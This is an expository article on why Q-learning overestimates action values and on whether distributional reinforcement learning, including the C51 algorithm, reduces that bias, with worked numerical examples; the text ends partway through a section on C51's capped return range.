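# Distributional reinforcement learning and the overestimation of values

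## Why Q-learning overestimates values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In many of its algorithms, the agent estimates how much reward will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary methods predict only the average outcome of each action. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole probability distribution of outcomes, so it can distinguish an action that always earns 5 from one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability.

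Researchers have known since 1993 that ordinary reinforcement learning methods tend to predict values that are too high. Whether distributional learning helps depends on which of three claims is meant. The strongest is that predicting a distribution removes the upward bias by itself. A weaker claim is that agents that learn distributions train better, which indirectly reduces the bias. The third is that a separate correction can use information from the learned distribution, especially how widely outcomes vary. All three rest on an explanation of how the bias arises, which is clearest in ordinary Q-learning.

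### States, rewards and Q-values

An agent acts in steps. At each step it observes a state s (the position on a chessboard, say, or the picture on the screen of a video game), takes an action a, and receives a number, the reward r, together with the next state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in states. Maximising the next reward alone would be short-sighted, so the agent's objective is the return, the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

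return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. The return is random because the environment and the policy may both be random. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the average, or expected, return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on.

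An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy could act perfectly by taking the highest-valued action in every state. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates those values from experience. It keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action, and after each step it corrects one of them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the highest estimate in the next state is 6, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × (6.4 − 5) = 5.14. The 6 is itself an estimate, because the agent has not yet seen the rewards that follow s′. Updating an estimate towards a target that contains another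 learned estimate is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from every step without waiting for the end of the game.

If the agent stores its estimates in a table, keeps trying every action in every state and lowers the learning rate suitably, the table converges to the correct values. This guarantee holds only in the limit of endless experience and does not cover problems too large for a table. The deep Q-network (DQN), published by Mnih and colleagues in 2015, replaces the table with a neural network that takes the screen of an Atari 2600 video game as input and outputs one Q-value per action. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists the devices that make this workable. A replay buffer stores past steps, and the algorithm trains on random samples from it. A separate target network, which in DQN is an older copy of the main one, computes the targets so that they do not shift with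 every update. Clipping turns every reward into −1, 0 or +1, but neither it nor the other devices change the maximum in the target.

### The maximum of noisy estimates

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced the fault to that maximum. Suppose that in some state each estimate equals the true value plus an error that averages zero, and write Q̂(a) for the estimate, Q(a) for the true value and a° for the truly best action. Whatever the errors turn out to be, the largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for a°. Averaging over the errors gives

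E[max Q̂(a)] ≥ E[Q̂(a°)] = Q(a°) = max Q(a).

Even when the estimate of each action's value is right on average, the largest estimate is on average higher than the true value of the best action, because taking the maximum favors estimates with upward errors. This bias is zero only if noise never lifts another action's estimate above that of the best action.

Suppose a state has ten actions, all truly worth 0, whose estimates have independent errors from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The highest estimate is below a number x only if all ten are, which has probability Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. The mean of this distribution is about 1.54, so a state worth 0 enters the target with a value of about 1.54 on average. The maximum is negative in only one of 1,024 cases. The average overestimate is about 0.56 with two actions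 and 2.51 with a hundred.

The bias grows slowly with the number of actions. *QSIM* (2026), which studies teams of agents that learn together, gives an upper bound for normally distributed errors that rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions. The bias is worse for teams because each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions. For errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε, Thrun and Schwartz found that the bias is exactly ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) when n actions have equal true value. With ten actions and ε = 1, that is 0.82.

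Overestimation is greatest when all actions have equal true values. It disappears when one action is so much better than the rest that errors cannot change which action has the highest estimate. Thrun and Schwartz expected the most overestimation in navigation, where many movements lead to nearly equally good places, and little in games where only a few moves are good.

Overestimation does not require random errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that if m actions have equal true values, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate must exceed the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever produced the errors. The paper illustrates this with ten actions whose true values are the same function of the state. It fits a polynomial for each action to noise-free samples of that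 function, taken at slightly different states for each action. The fitted curves therefore differ a little, and their maximum is above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passes through every sample but does worse between them, so fitting the training data better does not solve the problem.

### How bootstrapping multiplies the excess

An excess of 1.54 in one target might not matter much if it stayed there. Bootstrapping passes it on. Let b be the average amount by which the maximum overshoots in each state because of the errors there, and let e be the excess that settles in the estimates as a whole. Every target takes over the excess e of the next state, adds b, and multiplies by γ:

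e = γ(e + b), and therefore e = γb/(1 − γ).

The sum γb + γ²b + γ³b + … in Thrun and Schwartz's appendix gives the same result. A per-step excess of b = 0.1 grows to 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and to 9.9 at γ = 0.99. The formula assumes the same b in every state, so it describes a bad case rather than a typical one.

Thrun and Schwartz concluded that this overestimation can reverse the order of values in tasks that give a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it. Correct values in such tasks fall with distance from the goal, which is how the agent finds its way. With an overestimate of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, the last action before the goal has the value 1, the one before it 0.99 × (1 + 0.1) = 1.089, and the one before that 1.177. The values keep rising towards 9.9, so the highest lie farthest from the goal. With an overestimate of b per step, the order reverses once γ exceeds 1/(1 + b), here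 0.909. In their simulation of a robot that had to reach a goal around an obstacle, even the most successful of six function approximators learned nothing at γ = 0.98 or above. With one of the poorer ones, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1.

Random rewards also cause overestimation when Q-learning stores its values in a table. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested the algorithm on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets that lose about five cents on average and the option of walking away, which is worth nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, and after 100,000 rounds that each updated every action, Q-learning valued every bet between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that fell more slowly lowered the estimates to about $9.60, still far from a loss of five cents.

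The formula also predicts that a lower discount factor should reduce overestimation. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) tested this in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* with a DQN agent on CartPole, a simulation in which the agent has to keep a pole upright on a cart. At γ = 0.999, the network's estimate for the starting state was 1,459 above the true value of about 181. At γ = 0.97, the excess was 3.5, with no loss of performance. The excess fell more than four-hundredfold, while the factor γ/(1 − γ) fell only about thirtyfold, from 999 to 32, so the error made at each step must have shrunk as well. However, lowering γ changes which policy counts as best, and they warn that Q-learning may then miss the optimal one.

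Thrun and Schwartz already noted that independent errors with mean zero are an idealisation, and later work has examined how errors arise in neural networks. A network that raises its estimate for one state also raises it for similar states. According to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), a positive reward for action a in state s therefore also raises the value of a in the next state s′, which usually looks much like s. Other actions have their own outputs, so their values rise less. Action a then tends to have the highest value in s′, which raises the target, and the next update raises both values further. In the Atari game *Alien*, the maximising action was strongly biased towards the action just taken. Because this overestimation comes from generalisation between similar states as well as from the maximum, a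 remedy that addresses selection among independent errors may not correct the effect of generalisation.

In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) derived separate bounds on how fast positive and negative errors shrink. The bound for negative errors is tighter, as one would expect if the maximum amplifies positive errors. But a gap between two upper bounds is only indirect evidence, and particular runs may behave differently.

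### When the excess changes what the agent does

Overestimating values does no harm by itself. If two actions are worth 3.0 and 2.5 and both estimates are 9.9 too high, the agent compares 12.9 with 12.4 and still takes the first. Van Hasselt and colleagues observed that DQN plays Pong optimally while slightly overestimating values. Overestimation becomes harmful when its size differs between actions, or between the states they lead to.

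Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) study this in *ADDQ* with a choice between two doors, each of which opens on a row of slot machines. Suppose the left door leads to one machine that pays 0.1 on average, the right door leads to ten that each lose 0.1 on average, and all payouts have a standard deviation of 1. After 25 trials of each machine, the average payouts have errors of about 0.2. The highest average on the right is then typically about −0.1 + 1.54 × 0.2 = 0.21, so the right door looks better. After 100 trials each, that figure falls to 0.05 and the left door looks better. The overestimate shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials. Döring and colleagues prove a lower bound of that form, which also grows with the spread of the payouts and the number of machines.

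Overestimation partly corrects itself, because an agent that overrates an action will try it and see the result. Van Hasselt notes that this kind of exploration works in Q-learning's favour, and optimism about untried actions is a reasonable way to explore. But Q-learning also overestimates actions that the agent has tried thousands of times, as in the roulette example. With bootstrapping, the low reward is only one part of the target, and the other part, the estimated value of the next state, is again too high.

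In deep networks, the harm from overestimation can be visible during training. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN's scores in the games *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor* fell when its value estimates began to rise sharply. The same agent learned far more steadily on both games with a less biased target, which suggests that overestimation caused the drop.

### Double Q-learning and its descendants

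*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) divides the remedies into two groups. The first group uses a single Q-function both to choose the best next action and to estimate its value. These methods soften the maximum or reduce the noise that goes into it, for instance by averaging several successive estimates. The second group, which begins with van Hasselt's double Q-learning, separates these two steps.

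Double Q-learning keeps two tables, A and B, and at each step updates one of them, chosen at random with equal probability. To update A, the algorithm finds the action that A rates highest in the next state and uses B's value for that action in the target. To update B, it swaps the tables' roles. Because each step of experience trains only one table, the errors in B are unrelated to why A rates that action highest. In the ten-action example, A still overestimates the action it selects by 1.54 on average, but B's estimate of that action averages 0, the correct value.

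The ten-action example makes the method look better than it is, because no choice of action in it can be wrong. If two actions have true values of 1 and 0, again with standard normal errors, the worse action has the higher estimate in table A about 24 per cent of the time, and table B's estimate of that action averages 0. The double estimate therefore averages 0.76, below the true maximum of 1, while the ordinary maximum averages 1.20. Van Hasselt proved that the double estimate never exceeds the true maximum on average, and that it falls short whenever the first table sometimes picks an action that is not among the best.

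Double Q-learning can underestimate values by a large amount. Van Hasselt tested it and Q-learning on a small grid where each move gives a reward of −12 or +10 at random and the goal gives a reward of 5. The best action at the start is worth about 0.36. When Wagenbach and Sabatelli repeated the experiment, Q-learning's final estimate was 14.43 too high and double Q-learning's was 7.22 too low. Van Hasselt had also found that double Q-learning's estimates were little closer to the true values, but its policies were clearly better.

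Double DQN is the adaptation to neural networks that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed in 2015. DQN already has two networks, the main one and its older copy, so Double DQN lets the main network choose the next action and the copy value it:

target = r + γ Q_copy(s′, the action that Q_main rates highest in s′)

Double DQN changes nothing else in DQN. Across 49 Atari games, it raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human tester's level. Its weakness is that the target network is an earlier copy of the main network and shares most of its errors. Immediately after each update of the copy, the two networks are identical, so Double DQN's target is the same as DQN's.

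Ten years later, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, ran Double DQN on 57 Atari games and found that it still overestimated values in 56. The exception was *Montezuma's Revenge*, where their agents never earned any reward. Their own algorithm trains two Q-functions, as the original double Q-learning did. Each learns from its own random batches and uses the other's values in its targets. The two functions share every layer of one network except the last. Compared with Double DQN, this algorithm reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and scored higher in 47.

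Nagarajan and colleagues then separated the two functions further. Using two entirely separate networks reduced overestimation so much that values were often underestimated, and the gain in score over Double DQN shrank from 31 to 23 per cent. Also giving each network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates again and hurt performance badly. Past a certain point, then, making the two functions more independent harms learning more than the gain in accuracy helps it.

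Clipped double Q-learning was developed for continuous actions, such as the torques in a robot's joints, where an agent cannot compare all actions one by one. Instead, the agent trains a second network, the actor, to produce the action, and the network that estimates values is called the critic. This removes the explicit maximum, but the actor is trained towards actions the critic rates highly, so it still favours actions whose values are overestimated. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proved that this produces overestimation under mild assumptions and measured it on two simulated walking tasks. The Double DQN method hardly helped there, because the actor changes slowly and the current and older networks give values that are too similar. Two critics with an actor each, following the original double Q-learning, did better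 but still overestimated.

Their solution trains two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, asks both for the value of the next action, and puts the smaller answer into a single target for both:

target = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Here a′ is the action that the actor proposes in s′. If one critic overestimates the value of that action, the minimum may use the other critic's lower estimate instead. Taking the minimum also introduces a downward bias. For any fixed action with two independent standard normal errors, the smaller estimate is on average 0.56 below the true value, and bootstrapping amplifies underestimates just as it amplifies overestimates. In practice, the critics train on the same data towards the same target, so their errors are similar and the downward bias is smaller. The actor still biases the estimates upward, and nothing in the algorithm makes the two biases cancel.

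Fujimoto and colleagues deliberately accept the underestimation that comes from taking the minimum of two critics' estimates. An actor avoids actions that look worse than they are, so underestimates do not spread through the policy as overestimates do. Taking the minimum has since become a standard part of actor-critic agents, including Soft Actor-Critic and their own TD3.

Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested estimating the excess and subtracting it, and van Hasselt raised the idea again in 2010. He also noted that this is difficult because the size of the excess depends on the number of actions and on the unknown distributions of rewards and transitions. A learner that stores only averages doesn't record these distributions.

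### Measuring the bias

Overestimation is the average gap between estimated and true Q-values. The true values are unknown outside toy problems, so researchers estimate them from the rewards the agent collects. Nagarajan and colleagues interrupt training every 250,000 steps and let the agent play for 125,000 steps, almost always taking the action with the highest estimated value. For every state and action in each completed game, they compute the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. They measure overestimation as the average predicted value minus the average of these sums. Fujimoto and colleagues compare the critic's average value estimate over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 episodes that start from states in the replay buffer.

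Value estimates can only be checked against returns that measure the same thing. Agents for Atari games usually train on clipped rewards, so the returns must be clipped too. An agent that collects 200 points every ten steps has a clipped return of about 10 at γ = 0.99, but a score of 20,000 after a thousand steps. An estimate of 15 is therefore about 50 per cent too high, though it looks far too low next to the score. A smaller problem is that games that reach the time limit are missing the rewards that would have come after it. Nagarajan and colleagues replace these with the network's own estimate for the last state. This brings the network's bias into the return, but discounting shrinks the added term to less than 0.005 of its size for over 98 per cent of the steps in such a game.

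In Soft Actor-Critic, the critic learns the value of the rewards plus an entropy bonus for keeping the policy random. If researchers count only the rewards in their test games, the bonus looks like overestimation. For example, a bonus of 0.05 per step adds 4.95 to a correct estimate at γ = 0.99. With continuous actions, the entropy can also be negative, and leaving it out then hides real overestimation.

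Measured overestimation also depends on which policy's true value is subtracted from the estimate. Wagenbach and Sabatelli subtract the value of the optimal policy, while Nagarajan and colleagues subtract what the agent's current policy earns. A poor policy earns less than the optimal one, so the same estimate can be too low by the first measure and too high by the second. With either measure, the average error over many states can be near zero while the estimates for single actions are far too high or too low, and these differences in error between actions mislead the agent.

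Some papers divide the gap by the true value to compare tasks with different scales of reward, but this works badly when the true value is small. In the grid experiment, an excess of 14.43 over a true value of 0.36 is an error of about 4,000 per cent. The excess on CartPole was a hundred times larger, but it was only 800 per cent of the true value.

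## The distribution of returns and its Bellman equation

Q-learning keeps only the average of the return, which is itself a random quantity. Write Z(s, a) for the return after action a in state s. The return distribution lists the values that Z(s, a) can take and the probability of each, and its mean is the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = E[Z(s, a)]

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with one state and two actions. Action a₁ always pays ½, and action a₂ pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both lead back to the same state, and γ is ½. An agent that always takes a₁ gets a return of exactly ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. An agent that always takes a₂ gets R₀ + R₁/2 + R₂/4 + …, where each R is 0 or 1 at random. This sum is the binary number R₀.R₁R₂…, so the return is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Both policies have a mean return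 of 1, so Q-learning converges to the same value for both actions. The standard deviation of the return is 0 for the first policy and 0.58 for the second.

This spread is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment or the policy and remains however much data the agent collects. After a million tries of a₂, the next return can still be anywhere between 0 and 2. Overestimation comes from errors in the estimated means, which reflect epistemic uncertainty and shrink with more data. A wide return distribution therefore does not prove that its mean is badly estimated, although noisy returns make the mean harder to learn.

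### The distributional Bellman equation

Learning Q-values by bootstrapping rests on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values one step later:

Q(s, a) = E[R] + γE[Q(S′, A′)]

The capital letters mark random quantities: R is the reward, S′ the next state and A′ the action that the policy takes there. Bellemare and colleagues take away the averages:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′, A′)

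The D means that the two sides have the same distribution. They need not be equal on any one attempt, just as two fair dice have the same distribution but usually show different numbers.

Suppose an action always earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. Half the time it leads to a state where the return is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and half the time to a state where the return is always 5. Three operations turn these two distributions into the distribution of the action's return:

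- Shrink: multiply every possible return by γ. In the first state, 0 and 10 become 0 and 9, and in the second state 5 becomes 4.5.
- Shift: add the reward. The possible returns are now 1 and 10 in the first state and 5.5 in the second.
- Mix: weight each state's distribution by the probability of reaching that state. The return is 1 with probability ¼, 5.5 with probability ½ and 10 with probability ¼.

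The mean is 5.5, and the ordinary Bellman equation gives the same number, 1 + 0.9 × 5. Mixing combines the probabilities without changing the outcomes, so 1 and 10 remain separate possibilities. If the reward depends on the next state, each branch is shifted by its own reward. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) defines the operation in this more general form.

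According to *One-Step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Achab, Alami et al., 2023), one application of the distributional Bellman operator can multiply the number of possible returns by the number of states times the number of actions. A practical algorithm therefore has to project the result back onto a representation of fixed size after each application.

### A fixed policy has exactly one solution

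Bellemare and colleagues proved that, if the policy is fixed, repeatedly applying the three operations to arbitrary guesses at the return distributions makes the guesses converge to the true distributions. Their proof measures error with the Wasserstein distance. If two distributions are pictured as heaps of sand of equal weight, the simplest version of this distance is the smallest average distance the grains must travel to turn one heap into the other. For example, turning a guaranteed return of 1 into a return spread evenly between 0 and 2 moves the grains by ½ on average.

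Suppose we apply these operations to two different sets of guesses. Shifting moves both distributions by the same reward, so the distance between them stays the same. Shrinking multiplies that distance by γ. Mixing uses the same weights for both sets, so the new distance cannot exceed the largest distance between any pair of corresponding distributions being mixed. In each round, then, the largest distance over all states and actions falls to at most γ times what it was, which makes the combined operation a contraction. By Banach's fixed point theorem, a contraction leaves exactly one set of distributions unchanged, and repeating it converges to that set from any starting point. The true return distributions satisfy the equation, so they are that set.

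In the binary example, suppose the policy always takes a₂ and the first guess is a return of 0 with probability 1. After one round, the estimated return is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After two rounds, it is 0, ½, 1 or 1½ with equal probability, and after ten rounds it has 1,024 equally likely values between 0 and almost 2. The estimate's distance from the true distribution starts at 1 and halves in every round.

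The result depends on how one measures error. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. In the binary example it never falls below its maximum of 1, because every estimate puts all its probability on finitely many values, and the true distribution gives those values no probability. As Bellemare and colleagues note, Chung and Sobel showed in 1987 that the operation does not contract in total variation. It also does not contract in the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which many algorithms minimise in training.

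### Why the guarantee fails for control

Control is the task of finding the best policy, rather than evaluating a given one. The agent now sets A′ to the action with the highest estimated mean, and this choice changes as the estimates change. Averaging both sides of the distributional update gives the ordinary Q-learning update, so with exact updates the means converge to the optimal Q-values as fast as before, but the distributions may not converge.

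Bellemare and colleagues give an example in which an update increases the error in the estimated return distributions. A first state always leads to a second, without reward or discounting. In the second state, a₁ ends the game with a reward of 0, and a₂ ends it with a reward of ε + 1 or ε − 1, equally likely. If ε = 0.01, a₂ is slightly better, with a mean reward of 0.01. The agent's estimates are all correct except the one for a₂, which gives rewards of 0.99 or −1.01, equally likely. The Wasserstein error is only 0.02, but the estimated mean of a₂ is −0.01, so the agent prefers a₁. It therefore updates the first state's return to a certain 0, although the true return is 1.01 or −0.99. The largest Wasserstein error in any distribution rises from 0.02 to 1, while the largest error in any mean falls from 0.02 to 0.01.

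In this example, the same round of updates corrects the estimate for a₂, and the next round gives the first state the right distribution. The textbook *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) proves convergence whenever there is a single optimal policy.

Exact ties are worse, because the estimate may never settle. With ε = 0, both actions have a mean of 0, and the agent needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose it takes a₂ whenever the first state's estimated return is 0 with certainty, and a₁ otherwise. The estimate then alternates forever between 0 with certainty and an even chance of −1 or 1. This rule is contrived, and a fixed order of preference among tied policies restores a unique fixed point. Without such an order, the 2017 paper proves only that the estimates approach the set of distributions that an agent could produce by following optimal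 policies, perhaps a different one at each step. In the binary example, taking a₁ once and a₂ at every later step gives a return spread evenly between ½ and 1½. An agent that chose a₂ with the same probability at every step could not produce this distribution.

Bellemare and colleagues left open whether such instability arises in practice. Achab and colleagues tested a small problem with two states and two actions in which every policy is optimal. They applied the updates exactly, with each distribution limited to four possible values, and the distributions were unstable. To fix this, they kept only the randomness of the first step and replaced everything after it with its mean, so the target is r + γ times the highest mean in the next state. Tied actions have the same mean, so the choice between them no longer affects the target, and the updates converge. However, the agent learns nothing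 about how random the later rewards are. On three Atari games, this variant scored about as well as C51, the algorithm from the 2017 paper. This hints that the full distribution may not be the source of the gains, but the evidence is thin, with only three runs per game.

Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, keep the full distribution and change the objective. They penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy, with a weight called the temperature. The penalised problem has only one optimal policy, and its action probabilities vary smoothly with the estimated values, so a tiny error no longer switches the choice from one action to another. They prove that the distributions then converge. The resulting policy is optimal only for the penalised problem, and lowering the temperature to zero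 does not by itself ensure that the policies converge. They therefore estimate the values at a second temperature that falls faster than the one used for acting. If the reference policy is uniform, the limiting policy chooses among all the best actions with equal probability. In one of their examples, one action returns 2 and another returns 0 or 4 with equal probability, so the return under this policy is 2 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4 and 4 with probability 1/4.

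The standard methods still have this problem, and *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) lists the instability of control among the field's central theoretical difficulties. However, this instability concerns the shape of the distribution, while overestimation concerns the mean.

### The largest mean is still in the target

After a step with reward r and next state s′, a standard distributional algorithm builds its target in two moves. It first finds the action a* with the largest mean in s′, and then shrinks and shifts that action's whole distribution:

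target distribution = distribution of r + γZ(s′, a*)

The mean of this target is r + γ max E[Z(s′, a′)], which is the Q-learning target. The learned means are subject to error, so the maximum over them still has the upward bias that Thrun and Schwartz described. Recent methods, such as the one in *Flow-based Policy With Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Trajectory Optimization* (2026), define the best action in the same way.

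An agent that learns return distributions overestimates values when it assigns too much probability to good outcomes. Suppose one action in s′ always returns 5 and another returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The agent knows the first distribution exactly but believes the second action returns 10 with probability 0.56. It selects the second action because its estimated mean is 5.6, and with γ = 0.9 the mean of the target is 0.54 too high. If the agent instead believed the probability was 0.44, it would select the first action and the target would be correct. When both errors are equally likely, the mean of the target is 0.27 too high on average, even though the agent learns entire distributions.

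Much of the earlier work on return distributions was mainly meant to let agents choose actions using more than the mean. Jaquette (1973), in *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion*, ranked policies first by their mean return, then among ties by the smallest second moment (the average of the squared return), then by the largest third moment, and so on. In the binary example, this criterion selects the certain return of 1. Sobel (1982), in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, studied the variance of the return. *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2012) already uses a distributional Bellman equation and fits simple families of distributions to it, to make agents sensitive to risk. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) extends such methods to objectives other than the mean. The agent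 of Bellemare and colleagues learns the distribution but acts on its mean, and they left action selection based on the full distribution to future work.

### Why the distribution might help anyway

Bellemare and colleagues found it surprising that learning a distribution should make any difference to an agent that maximises the mean. They argued that it matters when the agent uses an approximation, such as a neural network, and offered several hypotheses about why. None of these implies that the bias of the maximum disappears. At most, the estimated means would be more accurate, so the maximum would select smaller errors.

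The first hypothesis is reduced chattering. A policy chatters when it fails to settle because the agent approximates its values. The preferred action keeps changing, and the targets change with it. A network that takes small steps towards each new target blends the successive distributions, so its estimates may change less abruptly. Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, restate this as the claim that modelling a distribution may lower the variance of the predictions.

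The second hypothesis is that the distributional loss is easier to optimise. The 2017 agent trains by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between distributions over a fixed set of outcomes, which is reasonably easy to do. The same paper reports that early experiments with the divergence between continuous densities did not work well. If this hypothesis is right, the benefit may come from a particular loss function and not from distributions in general.

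The third is that a distribution gives the network more to predict. Predicting the probability of each possible return is a separate learning task, and it may teach the network features of the game that predicting only the average would not. Other methods also add auxiliary tasks, but here the extra predictions are about the return that the agent is trying to maximise.

Bellemare and colleagues also suggested that distributions help when the agent cannot observe everything that matters. In Pong, the exact moment a point registers depends on internal memory that the screen does not show. Over five consecutive frames, their agent predicted a distribution with two peaks, one for a reward still to come and one for a reward already received. An average would have fallen between the two and matched neither case. Finally, limiting returns to a fixed range builds in an assumption about the task,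 and they found that a similar limit on the values in DQN worsened performance in most games.

Lyle and colleagues narrow down where any of these benefits could arise. If a distributional learner and an ordinary one have the same means, they prefer the same actions, so a distributional agent that chooses actions by its means can do better only where those means differ from the ordinary learner's.

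## Categorical distributions on a fixed range of returns (C51)

Bellemare and colleagues used a histogram to store return distributions at a fixed size. Their 2017 agent, C51, gives a probability to each of 51 fixed returns, called atoms, and learns only the probabilities. C51 still picks the action with the highest mean in the next state, so the maximum that causes overestimation stays in the target. But its atoms run from −10 to 10, and no estimate can leave that range. This limit can hide overestimation or even turn it into underestimation, and it would do the same in an agent that learned only averages.

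### One update

N atoms between V_min and V_max have a spacing of (V_max − V_min)/(N − 1). For C51 that is 20/50 = 0.4, so the atoms lie at −10, −9.6, −9.2 and so on up to 10. The network is DQN's except for its last layer. Where DQN outputs one Q-value per action, C51 outputs 51 numbers per action, θ₁ to θ₅₁, and a softmax turns them into positive probabilities that sum to 1:

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j)

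The Q-value is the mean of this distribution, Σ z_i p_i, where z_i is the i-th atom. Given a stored step with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, C51 makes one update as follows:

1. The target network outputs a distribution for every action in s′. C51 computes the means and selects the action a* with the highest one.
2. It takes the distribution of a* and moves each atom z_j to r + γz_j. Each atom takes its probability with it.
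3. It projects the result back onto the 51 fixed atoms, which gives the target probabilities m₁ to m₅₁.
4. It adjusts the main network by gradient descent to lower the cross-entropy −Σ m_i log p_i, where the p_i are the probabilities that the network now gives for action a in s.

C51 is trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, so training it resembles training a network to sort inputs into 51 classes. Lowering the cross-entropy also lowers the Kullback-Leibler divergence between target and prediction, because the two losses differ only by the target's entropy, which the prediction does not affect. The projection is necessary because the moved atoms almost never land exactly on the fixed ones, and the divergence is infinite when the target gives probability to a return that the prediction rules out.

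The loss ignores how far apart the atoms are. If the target puts all its probability on 2.8, a prediction that puts 90 per cent on 3.2 and the rest on 2.8 has the same loss as one that puts the 90 per cent on −10 instead. Bellemare and colleagues would have preferred to minimise the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the distance between atoms and in which their convergence proof holds. But an agent learns from sampled steps, and the Wasserstein distance does not work as a loss on samples.

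### Why the projection leaves the mean alone

Suppose the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99. The atom at 2 moves to 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, between the fixed atoms at 2.8 and 3.2. Since 2.98 is 45 per cent of the way from 2.8 to 3.2, the projection gives 45 per cent of the atom's probability to 3.2 and 55 per cent to 2.8. The weighted mean of these two atoms is 0.55 × 2.8 + 0.45 × 3.2 = 2.98, which is where the atom was before the projection.

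The same holds for every atom that lands inside the range. If they all do, the projected target has the mean r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the same as the Q-learning target. The projection then doesn't change the upward bias of the maximum.

Rowland and colleagues showed why preserving the mean matters. They proved that a version of the algorithm with one table entry per state and action converges, and that the best action under its limiting distributions is optimal. The proof requires a single optimal policy and targets that stay inside the range. They note that a projection that moved each atom to its nearest neighbour would not allow the same guarantee. With C51's settings, when the reward is 0, multiplying by 0.99 moves an atom by at most 0.1, which is less than half the spacing, so rounding would put every atom back where it started. Discounting would then have no effect, and a state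 fifty steps from a reward would look as good as the state next to the reward, although the correct value of the farther state is about 40 per cent lower.

Their proof covers an update that mixes the target into the old distribution with a weight that shrinks towards zero during learning. C51 instead takes a gradient step on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) notes that their analysis did not explain the role of this loss. According to *ES-C51* (Tandon, Vamplew and Foale, 2025), Kastner and colleagues have since extended the theory to this loss. Whether a gradient step moves the mean as Q-learning would is a separate question, because a target with the right mean does not guarantee a prediction with the right mean.

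Rowland and colleagues also showed that the projection gives the closest distribution the atoms can represent under the Cramér distance, which integrates the squared difference between two distributions' cumulative probabilities. For a fixed policy, each round of Bellman update and projection multiplies the distance between two estimates by at most √γ, so the estimates converge. The limit is slightly wrong because 51 atoms cannot represent every distribution. Its squared distance from the true distribution is at most the atom spacing divided by 1 − γ, which for C51 is 0.4/0.01 = 40. Two distributions on a range 20 wide can never have a squared distance above 20, so the bound is uninformative for C51 and would become informative only with more than 101 atoms on the same range.

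The projection keeps the mean but widens the distribution. A return that is certain to be 2.98 becomes either 2.8 or 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each round of bootstrapping adds up to 0.04 of variance, and at γ = 0.99 the total can reach about 2, or a standard deviation of 1.4. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that the distributions learned on Atari, where the games are deterministic, often looked close to a bell curve, and they suspected that this kind of rounding was the cause. Part of the spread that C51 learns therefore comes from the grid, so the spread is not a direct measure of how random the game is.

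### The range caps every estimate

C51 lowers the mean of the target whenever it moves an atom from above the range back to the top. With a reward of 1, the atom at 10 moves to 10.9, which is above the highest fixed atom, so C51 moves it back to 10. The atoms at 9.6 and 9.2 also land above 10 and lose 0.50 and 0.11 when C51 moves them back.

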